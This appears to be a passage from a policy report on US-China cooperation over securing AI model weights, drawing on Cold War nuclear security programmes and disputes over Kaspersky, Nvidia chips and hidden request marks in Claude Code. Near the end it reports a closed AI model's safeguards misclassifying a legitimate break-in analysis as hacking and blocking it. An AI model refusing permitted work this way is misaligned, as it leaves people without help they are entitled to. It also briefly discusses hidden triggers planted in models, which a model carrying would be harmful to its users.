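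The two governments signed an access agreement in September 2001, but it did little more than specify which Americans could visit, how often and for how long. When GAO auditors asked to see two sites the following July, the ministry refused because their names weren't on the agreed list. In January 2003 Russia was still keeping the Energy Department out of 98 of the 133 buildings in the weapons complex. Russian officials there told the auditors they would probably never open the most sensitive areas.

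Other Russian organisations were much more welcoming. The navy asked the Energy Department for help with 36 warhead sites, and the Americans had installed at least basic protection at 33 of them by early 2003. Over the same period, the Defense Ministry directorate that stored warheads let the Pentagon into only two sites, for demonstrations. American officials suggested the navy may have found the Energy Department's civilian experts easier to accept than military personnel.

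Access was also good at two chemical weapons depots, because Russia had already declared its stockpile and international inspectors visited regularly. But the health ministry closed five biological sites to the Pentagon. Pentagon officials thought the ministry feared that accepting help would amount to admitting that the sites had worked on Soviet biological weapons. A government may therefore refuse help because it wants to hide something it has done, even if the visitors have no interest in stealing anything.

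Americans also had reasons to hold back. In January 2003 new guidelines barred most help to bases where Russia handled warheads for use on missiles and submarines, because better security there might also improve Russia's ability to fight a nuclear war. By then the Energy Department had installed equipment at 24 such navy sites. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States often kept Russians out of its own nuclear sites, even when a visit would have helped both countries protect their sites.

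According to the National Academies' *Political Challenges to Cooperation on Nonproliferation*, written by a joint committee of American and Russian experts, security agencies in both countries would typically rather refuse foreigners access than support cooperation. An official may lose their career for admitting a spy but will probably face no consequences for turning away a useful engineer.

### Substitutes for a visit

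The Energy Department suspended new work at six weapons laboratories in September 1999 because it couldn't get in. Four months later it issued rules for doing without full access:

1. The American team asks to enter the building in the normal way.
2. If the Russian site refuses, the two sides agree on other evidence. This can be photographs and videotapes from before and after the work, a look around by a single American, a signed statement from the site's director, or some combination.
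3. Officials in Washington approve the arrangement and write it into the contract.
4. The site does the work and supplies the evidence, and only then does the Energy Department pay.

By 2003 the department had used photographs and video to assess the weak points of part of one building at Snezhinsk, and it had ordinary access to the rest. It hadn't yet used photographs and video this way in any other building. The National Academies were more positive in 2005, reporting that joint working groups had solved most access problems. Some buildings may have opened between 2003 and 2005, but in 2010 Russia was still keeping major plants in three closed cities out of the programme.

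The Russians could protect their secrets better when the Americans handed over equipment for them to install, but the results were poor. At Sarov, American teams supplied parts for buildings they couldn't enter. Reviewers found that security had improved a little but the risk of theft remained high.

The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing for Russian warhead depots and began delivering it in late 1997. Russia's Defense Ministry agreed to put it up at its own expense, but had installed only about a third by spring 2002, and wouldn't say where. The ministry lacked the money to pay contractors, and the Pentagon wouldn't pay for work it couldn't inspect.

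The Americans could also waste effort when they didn't inspect the material at a site. At Tomsk-7, another weapons site, an American team didn't verify what it was protecting and installed systems around material that posed little danger. At Elektrostal, a fuel factory, the Russians let the Americans protect only low-enriched uranium, which is of little use for making bombs, and kept them away from the highly enriched uranium.

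Photographs can prove that a site has a vault door, but not that staff close it. On visits to nine sites for the 2001 report, GAO auditors found one gate open and unattended because staff disliked using its combination locks. At another site, guards ignored the metal detectors when the visitors set them off. The directors of both sites could still have truthfully certified that they had new equipment.

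The earlier inequality includes what the helper loses by helping, but in Russia the side receiving the help usually worried more. In an invented example, a new alarm system would cut the yearly chance of a theft by 4 percentage points if staff used it properly, and a theft would do the host 1,000 units of harm. If regular visits make proper use 90 percent likely and photographs make it 60 percent likely, the host can expect to gain 36 units with visits and 24 with photographs. It should offer only photographs if it thinks visitors would learn secrets worth more than 12 units beyond what the photographs reveal. A host that sincerely wants to stop thieves can therefore still refuse an inspection.

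Basic protection required much less access than a full system. At warhead sites, the first round of work cost about $1 million per site and covered basics such as fences and vehicle barriers, which the Americans could provide without studying the site closely. A full system cost about $10 million and required a "vulnerability assessment", a detailed study of how someone might get in, which would be extremely useful to a thief or a spy.

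The Energy Department gave priority to stopping single employees and small groups of criminals over stopping terrorists with explosives, because this let it protect more material within its budget. The result resembles the middle security level that best suits limited cooperation on AI, though American teams weren't deliberately leaving openings for American spies.

### Measuring devices that answer yes or no

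Another way to protect secrets is to let a visitor measure something without seeing the measurements. American and Soviet scientists used an early version of this in 1988, when they measured the power of each other's underground nuclear tests. Each team lowered a cable into the hole beside the other's bomb. The explosion destroyed the cable from one end, and the scientists calculated the bomb's power from how fast the cable shortened. Hecker recalled that the timing of other signals could have revealed something about the bomb's design, so each team could take only the agreed measurements.

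Engineers later built devices that enforced such limits. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began looking for ways to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. Radiation from a weapon part reveals details of its design, so the engineers put the detector and a computer behind an "information barrier" that hid the readings from the inspector. The computer compared the readings with limits both sides had agreed on, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and then turned on a green or a red light.

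In August 2000, American scientists showed Russian visitors at Los Alamos a system of this kind working on a real weapon component. The method worked technically, but the three-way project ended in 2002 without putting it into regular use. The system also gave less assurance than an ordinary measurement, because a green light confirmed only what the computer had tested, and the inspector had to trust that nobody had rigged the equipment.

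For AI labs, the equivalent might be a program that checks a lab's settings against an agreed list and reports only a pass or a fail. It would work best for simple facts, such as whether every account with access to the weights requires a physical key. An inspector couldn't use it to find out whether staff lend each other their keys.

### What the Americans learned by helping

Russian suspicions were reasonable. Hecker said he had wanted to visit the Soviet laboratories partly because American intelligence agencies had spent so much trying to find out about them. He thought his conversations with Soviet scientists at the 1988 test were worth millions as intelligence. In the 1990s the Russians at first told the Americans that they had no counterpart to Sandia, the third American weapons laboratory, but they later turned out to have one in Moscow.

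The programme may also have increased what the Americans knew about Russian nuclear security. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), Energy Department officials valued visits to Russian sites partly because they showed what condition security was in. Pessimists expect hardening an AI lab to have the opposite effect, reducing what a rival knows.

Hecker (2023) says in *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a history of the laboratory contacts, that the work compromised neither country's secrets, that nobody stole a Russian nuclear weapon, and that losses of material were minimal. He helped lead the work, so he has reason to judge it kindly, and nobody can say how many thefts would have happened without it. But American agencies had many chances to complain about Russian spying through the programme, and no spying scandal ended it.

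### Why Russia ended the work

The legal agreement behind the Nunn-Lugar programme expired in June 2013. Joint work on nuclear security continued under another agreement until December 2014, when Russia ended nearly all of it in response to American sanctions over its actions in Ukraine. The Americans had planned to keep helping until the start of 2018.

Hecker's account suggests that the partnership was already in trouble. Russia no longer wanted help securing its own sites, but still wanted joint science and civilian nuclear projects. The United States was willing to continue the security work, but withheld approval for the rest after the Ukraine crisis began. Hecker writes that each government treated what the other wanted as a favour. Lindemuth had earlier pointed out that the United States had rebuffed Russian proposals for joint science and hadn't kept some of its promises.

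Russia's recovery also affected the cooperation. The National Academies describe the aid relationship as a necessary result of the economic crisis after the Soviet collapse, and had hoped to replace it with an equal partnership. Lev Ryabev, a former Soviet nuclear weapons minister, argued that other disputes must not undermine cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons. The cooperation withstood such disputes for years, until the war in Ukraine undermined it.

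The break left some work unfinished. At one site the Americans couldn't confirm that the Russians had completed several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors. At another, Russia backed out before signing a $1 million contract to move the guards' building so they could respond faster, and a $300,000 contract to update alarm software.

Russia kept the equipment it had received, but the United States lost most of its ability to observe the sites. The experts GAO interviewed for its 2020 report thought Russia was probably still guarding against outsiders, but not adequately against theft by its own staff. By then, American law barred the nuclear security agency from paying for most new work in Russia. The experts thought any future cooperation would mainly involve training and sharing good practices as equals.

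### The exchanges with Chinese weapons laboratories

American and Chinese weapons scientists also worked together in the 1990s, until accusations of spying ended the exchanges. Their contacts went back to the 1970s, when Chinese delegations began visiting Los Alamos, where they saw only unclassified research. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how both sides learned from these early meetings. At a Washington banquet in 1979, Harold Agnew, who had run Los Alamos, talked with a Chinese physicist without knowing that the man had led experimental work on China's bomb. Agnew later visited China's nuclear test site. With his hosts' permission, he took home pieces of drilled rock and gave them to Los Alamos to help interpret the shock waves from Chinese tests.

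*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) traces the formal exchanges to a State Department request in July 1994. They ran from 1995 to 1998 and covered arms control and ways to guard nuclear material. Officials hoped the exchanges would lead to a Chinese version of the Russian security programme.

In 1999 the Cox committee, which also made the W-88 allegations, accused China of using the exchanges to steal weapons secrets. The United States then cancelled the exchanges, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). In *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999), Di Capua replied that elaborate controls had protected American secrets from the start and that the exchanges were only beginning to produce benefits. Di Capua worked at Livermore, one of the American laboratories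 involved, and so had an interest in defending the exchanges.

But Samore (1999), who advised President Clinton on nonproliferation, pointed out in *Security of US Nuclear Labs* that auditors had warned in 1988 about scientists from China and other sensitive countries visiting the laboratories without proper security controls. That warning came years before the formal exchanges, so it doesn't contradict Di Capua, but it helps explain why Congress was ready to believe the worst.

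The Russian programme survived much more intrusive visits, probably because poorly secured plutonium was an urgent danger and both governments could point to buildings they had secured. The Chinese exchanges were small and had produced few results yet, so American politicians could end them without appearing to lose much. Talks about AI security would be in the same position in their first few years.

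The two countries later cooperated on a safer subject, civilian nuclear security, and a training centre for it opened in Beijing in 2016. Hecker says cooperation with the United States helped China improve how it guards its nuclear material. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed restarting the laboratory exchanges too, beginning with less sensitive work that would benefit both sides.

### What would be different at an AI lab

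Russia accepted help in the 1990s largely because it couldn't pay its guards or replace its fences. China's leading AI companies can afford locks, engineers and consultants, so American money would buy little access to their labs. American companies need Chinese money even less. Each side would have to offer something the other couldn't easily buy, such as a warning that a gang had found a particular way to break in.

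Suspicion would also be harder to overcome in AI, because visitors from a rival state would have reason to want the model weights they had come to help protect. Russia closed three quarters of its weapons complex to the United States, which had no use for the plutonium inside. China and the United States are therefore unlikely to let each other into the rooms that hold their best models.

The substitutes for visits would be less convincing too. A concrete block in a photograph will probably still be there next month, but an engineer can change a network setting minutes after taking a screenshot of it. A director's statement would be more credible if the director risked punishment at home for lying, but neither government would want to prosecute one of its own companies for misleading a rival.

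Outside inspectors might make some of this easier, as they did at the chemical depots. A lab that already lets independent auditors check its security could give a rival government a short summary of their findings without admitting anyone new. The summary would have to leave out the weaknesses the auditors found, so it would help the rival judge the danger but not fix it.

The first round of work at Russian warhead sites is the most promising precedent for AI labs. It was cheap, standard and useful against outsiders, and the Americans didn't need to study each site in detail. Basic advice on protecting model weights has the same advantages, and a lab can follow it without admitting foreign engineers. The Russian navy's example suggests starting with whichever labs or agencies ask for help, even if others have more dangerous models.

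It would also make sense to start with help that keeps working after relations break down. Russian guards could still use American fences after 2014, but the unfinished software update was lost. A dispute over Taiwan could end AI cooperation just as suddenly. A lab that had learned to run its own security would then be better off than one that relied on a rival's engineers for updates.

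## Which kinds of security help reveal little

A government that wants to keep terrorists out of a rival's labs could do anything from publishing a checklist to sending a team of engineers. A checklist reveals almost nothing about either side. A visiting team would learn a great deal about the lab, and the lab would learn which weaknesses the engineers know how to fix. The secrets of the country receiving help matter as much as those of the country giving it. Russia, for example, kept American teams out of buildings because of what they might see there.

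### Eight forms of help

The table ranks forms of help by how much they reveal about the two sides combined, starting with the least revealing. The ranking is a judgement, and someone could reasonably swap neighbouring rows.

| Form of help | What the receiver learns about the giver | What the giver learns about the receiver | Does it close the giver's own way in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published standards** | Almost nothing, since anyone can read them | Nothing, unless the receiver says what it has adopted | Only common routes, such as stolen passwords |
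| **General training** | Which dangers the trainers take most seriously | How skilled the trainees are and what they ask about | A little, as staff get better at spotting intruders |
| **Reports on criminal groups** | How closely it watches those groups | How quickly the receiver acts on a tip | Not directly, but a search for the gang may find the giver's spies |
| **Reports of particular flaws** | What its hackers can find | Little, if it tells the software's maker instead of the lab | Yes, wherever the flaw was the way in |
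| **Test tools** | Which attacks it knows how to test for | Nothing if the lab keeps the results, a lot if it shares them | Yes, for every weakness the lab finds and fixes |
| **Equipment** | How its own protection works | Where the lab uses the equipment, and what for | Possibly much of it, though the equipment could also hide a new way in |
| **Joint tests** | How its best testers work | The weaknesses they find together | Only the weaknesses the lab fixes |
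| **Visits** | What its experts notice and know how to fix | The lab's layout, staff, systems and habits | Some of it, but the visitors may learn more than they lose |

A country that gives flaw reports or test tools has more to hide than the lab receiving them, so its intelligence agencies are the most likely to object. Objections to joint tests and visits will probably come from the lab and its government.

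The last column doesn't follow the ranking. A one-page report of a software flaw can shut the giver's spies out of every lab that uses the software. A week-long visit to fix one door might leave those spies knowing more than before, so the lab has good reason to refuse it.

Reports on criminal groups already have some official support. *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that experts also saw room for the two countries to work together on shared cybersecurity weaknesses. A warning about a gang's methods and servers could help a lab without anyone discussing the lab's defences.

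A government that only offers advice can't tell whether anyone has followed it, but larger agreements would need proof of compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a few known data centres, so that inspectors could monitor everything the model does. Another party would have to be able to check that the weights were secure there, which gives governments a reason to arrange visits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the ideal inspector as a trusted third party that reports only general findings, and proposes building that role into AI chips, which each side would then have to trust.

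### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied an earlier version of this problem, asking when a state will give a rival technology that makes the rival's nuclear weapons safer and more secure. The main example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the right code from detonating a weapon. It protects against thieves and against officers who act without orders.

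In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. It did so out of self-interest, because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without permission could have started a nuclear war. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Ding, say that both sides saw the benefit and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

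The United States had similar reasons to want locks on Chinese and Pakistani weapons, but it didn't share the technology with either country. Ding explains this by how complicated the technology is and how well the experts know each other. Later locks were more closely integrated into the weapon, so explaining one properly could reveal how the weapon worked. Engineers also pass on much of what they know about such devices by working together, because a written description leaves too much out. Experts with a history of contact are better at this and at agreeing on what they won't discuss.

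American and Soviet scientists had been meeting since the late 1950s, for example at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear dangers. RAND concludes that the lack of similar earlier contact with China and Pakistan hindered cooperation with them, even though circumstances otherwise tended to favour sharing.

Russia in the 1990s also fits this explanation. American and Russian weapons scientists ran an exchange on warhead safety and security from 1994 to 2005. They agreed on security rules beforehand and shared general techniques rather than particular designs.

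### How far these cases can carry the argument

A few cases can make an explanation plausible, but they can't rule out others. The Soviet Union learned about a simple lock in the 1960s. The cases of China and Pakistan came decades later, when the locks were complicated and the experts had less shared history. Either difference could explain the result, and so could the politics of the time.

The Pakistani case has at least two other explanations. According to RAND, American officials feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to launch. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also forbids the five recognised nuclear powers to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and it is debatable whether providing a lock counts as help. The treaty doesn't explain the Chinese case, because China is one of the five.

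But the Chinese case also poses a problem for Ding's argument. Chinese delegations had been visiting Los Alamos since the 1970s, so the two countries' experts had some contact. They had much less contact than the Americans and Russians did in the 1990s, and the accusations of 1999 then made any nuclear help to China politically dangerous.

Later work with China suggests that how much security help reveals depends on the subject as well as the relationship. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford researchers worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on topics including security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Both sides could work on that subject without going into warhead designs. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, says rivalry has since derailed official engagement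 on nuclear security. But experts from both countries met in July 2026 at the training centre the two governments had opened near Beijing ten years earlier.

The coded-lock case is a limited guide for AI labs mainly because sharing the locks didn't hinder American spying. An American agent could still photograph a missile that a Soviet officer couldn't fire without a code, so *s* in the earlier inequality was close to zero. Ding's cases are therefore useful evidence about *R*, what help reveals about the giver, but they can't show whether a state would help a rival close a route its own spies were using.

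The worry about Pakistan has a counterpart in AI. A lab that trusts its security might train a model it would otherwise have considered too dangerous to keep. If so, good security advice could make a theft less likely but more harmful.

### Comparing four areas of AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues look for areas of technical AI safety where rival states could cooperate at low risk. They rate each area by the four risks mentioned earlier: advancing dangerous AI capabilities for everyone, helping a rival catch up, exposing other national secrets, and giving a rival a chance to do damage. Secrets could leak if, for example, researchers studying how AI might attack a country's power grid needed to know how the grid works.

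The comparison covers four areas. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, infrastructure is shared computers and software tools, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
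|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate in, though they don't tell governments to avoid the other two. They rate protocols best because writing one mostly means agreeing on things both sides already know. However, states and companies sometimes use standards talks to favour their own industries.

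These ratings are the reasoned opinions of 22 researchers, none of whom lists a Chinese institution, and a Chinese panel might have different concerns. Bucknall and colleagues also leave the benefits of cooperation for later work, and a ranking by risk alone will tend to favour help that achieves very little.

Bucknall and colleagues include standards for securing weights among the protocols. Researchers from both countries could work on encryption for very large models and on common specifications for security hardware, while each company's own defences would stay confidential. They could also develop ways for outsiders to confirm that a lab has suitable protection without getting access to the weights. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such work must not reveal weaknesses in existing systems.

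The "minimal" rating seems right for common specifications but too low for outside checks. Bucknall and colleagues themselves point out, when discussing verification, that inspectors in a data centre could learn what security systems it has and where its hardware is vulnerable. Carrying out the inspections a standard calls for is therefore much riskier than writing the standard.

Talks about protocols can also reveal things that a government wanted to keep secret. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes two ways this could happen in unofficial dialogues. A participant might deliberately reveal how capable a country's AI is to build trust. Participants might also reveal capabilities unintentionally, since they can't easily discuss which research their companies are funding without hinting at what those companies can do.

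Guest and Williams think best practices for AI developers are safe to discuss, as long as nobody brings up unpublished technical details. They say some of these practices, such as protection against espionage, would keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Their two main concerns are spreading know-how and revealing how advanced a country's AI is. Neither covers the intelligence a government would lose if its rival took the advice.

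### When the advice is already public

The safest help in the table is help that a rival can already get for free, so offering it may achieve nothing.

Labs don't follow all the security advice they read, just as many organisations hadn't installed the available fix when WannaCry struck. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some AI developers have made no public commitments on security, and companies may lack the information or resources to develop adequate protection alone. Advice can't supply the resources, but it can help a security manager persuade a chief executive to spend the money.

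Official endorsement could help with that, because it affects what engineers build. NIST's approval helped keep Dual_EC_DRBG in products for years after outsiders had warned about it, which shows that endorsement can also spread a bad idea.

A lab will probably take security advice more seriously from its own government than from a rival's. The two governments could therefore agree on a short list of practices and each recommend it to its own labs. Kimmel proposes that the US government ask for public comments on AI cooperation, including which practices industry supports and both governments might jointly endorse.

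The United States and China should be able to find some common principles. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. It found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong agreement that users should get enough information about AI systems. However, the documents were collected in April 2024, and the American side of the comparison relied heavily on an order by President Biden that the Trump administration has since revoked. Agreement in policy documents is also much easier to reach than agreement on a lab's security measures.

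Explaining security measures may help other labs more than endorsing them. A lab can't learn from a long public list which five measures to take first, or which ones researchers will try to get round. Engineers who have introduced a two-person approval rule could describe how they kept it from severely slowing work. That would reveal something about their own lab, but they could limit themselves to problems they had already solved.

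The value of public advice depends on how much it raises the chance that a lab adopts the recommended practice. In an invented example, a practice would cut the terrorists' yearly chance of theft by 5 percentage points and end 4 percent of the spying by the state giving the advice. The lab has a 40 percent chance of adopting the practice unprompted and a 60 percent chance with official endorsement. If a theft would do 1,000 units of harm and a year's spying is worth 200 units, the state's expected gain from endorsing the practice is 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10 units, and its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.04 × 200 = 1.6 units.

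If endorsement raised the chance to only 41 percent, the giver would gain 0.5 and lose 0.08. The gain would still be about six times the loss, because both depend on whether the lab changes what it does. Weak advice that reveals nothing therefore still benefits the giver on balance, but the benefit may be too small to justify the officials' time.

### Advice on protecting weights in use

Protecting weights while a model is running, when an ordinary computer has to decrypt them, is a good test of how much detail a government can safely give. It could offer advice at five levels of detail:

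1. Protect the weights while the model is running as well as when they are in storage.
2. Run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's administrator can't look inside.
3. Release the decryption key only after the chip has proved which software it is running, and switch off features meant for debugging.
4. Don't rely on this protection in one particular chip if an intruder could physically reach the machine.
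5. Use this method to extract the key from that chip, so that you can test your own machines.

The first two pieces of advice are public, and RAND's 2024 study of weight security recommends this kind of protection. Manufacturers' manuals cover much of the third. Whoever gives the advice might reveal a little by stressing one setting over others, since the lab could guess that attackers have been using that setting.

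The fourth piece of advice reveals much more because it names a chip. *AI Security Priorities* already publicly suggests that trusted execution environments may be inadequate for highly sensitive national security work, and proposes stronger hardware to protect weights. A government can safely repeat that general doubt. If it singles out one chip without a published reason, the lab will suspect that the government's spies know how to break that chip. The fifth discloses the attack itself, which the receiver could then use against the giver's own labs if they have the same chip.

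A Chinese lab would also reveal information by asking American officials to help protect its chips. If it told them which chips it had, they might learn that it owns some the US government tried to keep from it. If it uses Huawei chips instead, detailed questions could show the Americans how well those work. General advice avoids both problems because the lab doesn't have to say what equipment it owns.

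The first three steps would stop a gang that had hijacked an administrator's account but couldn't touch the machine. The last two matter mainly against someone who can get into the building or tamper with a delivery, which is much easier for an intelligence service than for a gang. Help with those two steps therefore reveals more about the government giving it and closes more of that government's own ways in, while doing less to stop terrorists. A government worried only about terrorists should usually stop at the third step.

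An intelligence agency that knows how to break one chip could recommend extra physical protection for every chip on the market. If there were eight chips, the lab couldn't tell which one had prompted the advice. But the lab would have to spend more, and it might ignore a warning that seemed too general.

But once a gang is selling a way to extract keys from that chip, the secret loses much of its value and the risk of theft rises. The giver should then name the chip, and can cite the gang's advertisement as its source.

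## Whether a rival will trust security technology it is given

Security products are a good place to hide spying tools because they need deep access to work. Antivirus software reads every file on a computer, and its maker can change what it does at any time by sending an update. A chip that protects model weights while the model runs has to handle the weights. A lab can read a rival's checklist and ignore anything odd in it, but it can't easily tell what a rival's product will do once it is running.

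Governments on both sides have already had to decide whether to trust each other's products. They have mostly decided not to, usually without public proof that the products had been used for spying.

### Kaspersky's antivirus software

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 90 days to begin removing products made by Kaspersky, a Moscow company that sells antivirus software worldwide. The department cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let intelligence agencies compel companies to help them. It didn't publish evidence that the software had been used to spy on anyone.

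A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had stolen NSA material from a home computer, apparently after locating it through Kaspersky's software. The New York Times also reported that Israeli spies had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian government hackers use the company's software to search for American code names.

Kaspersky confirmed part of this, saying that in 2014 its software had found NSA hacking tools on a home computer in the United States and copied an archive of them to the company for analysis. The company said its founder had ordered staff to delete the archive and that nobody else had received it. It also said the computer's owner had installed a pirated program containing malware, so other hackers could have taken the files.

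The software therefore sent secret American files to a Russian company, but antivirus products routinely copy suspicious files this way. The claim that Russian intelligence used the software as a search tool comes from unnamed officials. It may well be true, but no government has published technical evidence for it.

Congress wrote the removal into law that December, and in 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the law, ruling that it was a precaution rather than a punishment. In June 2024 the Commerce Department went further and banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. It argued that the Russian government could make the company hand over customers' data, install malicious code or withhold updates. Since 2017 Kaspersky had offered to let outsiders inspect its source code, and it had moved some of its data processing to Switzerland. Kaspersky said the department had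 acted on "theoretical concerns" and had turned down its offer of independent checks.

The concerns were theoretical, but inspection couldn't have removed them, because the department was worried about what Moscow might order later and inspectors can only examine existing code. That September, Kaspersky's software on many American computers deleted itself and installed another company's antivirus program. Some customers said nobody had warned them. It seems to have been a clumsy handover and not an attack, but it showed that a company could change what ran on its customers' computers after an inspection.

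### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

China had a similar worry about American chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Nvidia had designed this AI chip to comply with American export limits. The regulator didn't identify a backdoor. It relied on American statements, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It said US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature.

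In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smugglers from moving advanced chips to China. A July draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable methods, including on-site audits, certification by American companies, and "ping-based" checks, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 6 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be within 900 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

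Such a check reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing. However, the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key that its owner can't copy, using code the owner can't alter, or another machine could answer in its place. A lab using the chip would have to accept something in its most important computers that it couldn't fully inspect or remove.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that its chips contain any of these, and argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the NSA promoted in 1993, and in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia did not object to optional software that the customer controls, and later developed a program of that kind that can show which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia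 develops location tracking for AI chips*.

Nobody has published evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. American authorities did secretly track some AI shipments, according to Fortune (2025), but only those under investigation, and they typically hid the trackers in the packaging. Remote tracking by the chip itself was a possibility in 2025, and Congress may soon make it more likely. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could build the proposed checks, although the industry's trade group had called them "potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip bills for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In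 July, Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) had listed three such bills, including the Chip Security Act.

Beijing also had a commercial reason to complain, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that within two weeks of the summons, officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Either a real fear of backdoors or a plan to replace American chips where the state has most control would explain that emphasis.

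### The hidden marks in Claude Code

In the Claude case, researchers did find hidden code. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, which can read files and run commands on the user's computer. On 30 June 2026, Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published code from the program that changed the sentence giving the date in messages to the model. The code did this only when the user had set Claude Code to send its requests through an address other than Anthropic's.

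The code checked whether the computer's clock was set to a Chinese time zone, whether the address was on a hidden list of domains, and whether the address contained the name of a Chinese lab, such as "deepseek" or "moonshot". A Chinese time zone changed the dashes in the date to slashes. The other two results determined which of four nearly identical apostrophes appeared in "Today's". So each message could carry three yes-or-no answers that the user was unlikely to notice.

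An Anthropic engineer described the alleged backdoor in Claude Code as an experiment, begun in March, to catch unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. Anthropic removed it on 1 July, according to *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor* (Tom's Hardware). On 3 July an Alibaba insider confirmed to Caixin that the company would ban its staff from using Claude Code from 10 July (*Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns*, 2026). On 8 July a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry announced a "security backdoor". Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that this finding prompted Alibaba's ban, but the insider had confirmed the ban five days earlier.

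According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the warning in the database was that the code could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to Anthropic without their consent. This overstates what the code sent, which was a time zone and a label for a web address, though the hidden marks did go out without users' consent. Anthropic replied that it doesn't allow anyone to use Claude in China (Quartz, 2026). That is a fair reason to block users there but a poor reason to hide the check. "Backdoor" also normally means a way into a computer, and the published code gave nobody control of one.

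The security company Penligent points out that outsiders still don't know what Anthropic's servers did with the marks or how long they kept them. No one has shown that the program copied files for Anthropic to spy on, though it could have, because it needs access to files to be useful. The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who feared that a time zone check could later turn into sabotage.

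This case should worry supporters of security assistance the most. Anthropic's engineers tried to protect their models by secretly looking for Chinese labs. If an American company later offered those labs a security tool, the labs would have a documented reason to take it apart before using it.

### American suspicion of Chinese models and devices

Americans have similar fears about Chinese products. Xiao lists restrictions on imports of advanced humanoid robots and of connected power inverters, which convert electricity from solar panels into a form the grid can use. In 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication equipment in some Chinese inverters. The report relied on unnamed sources and didn't establish that anyone had used the equipment for spying or sabotage.

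*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026) reports that officials also floated banning Chinese models from government systems and using emergency powers to restrict business with their makers. It argues that treating Chinese open models as too risky while accepting American ones uses safety as cover for protectionism. The charge has some merit, because much of the administration's complaint was about distillation, which wouldn't make a model dangerous to its users. But users have a separate reason to be cautious, because someone may have planted a hidden trigger in a model.

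Companies often trust a rival country's products more than governments do. Many Chinese engineers used Claude Code, and their employers often paid for it. Hugging Face staff first tried to use a closed American model to help analyse the July break-in, but its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. They then turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### When the risk is worth taking

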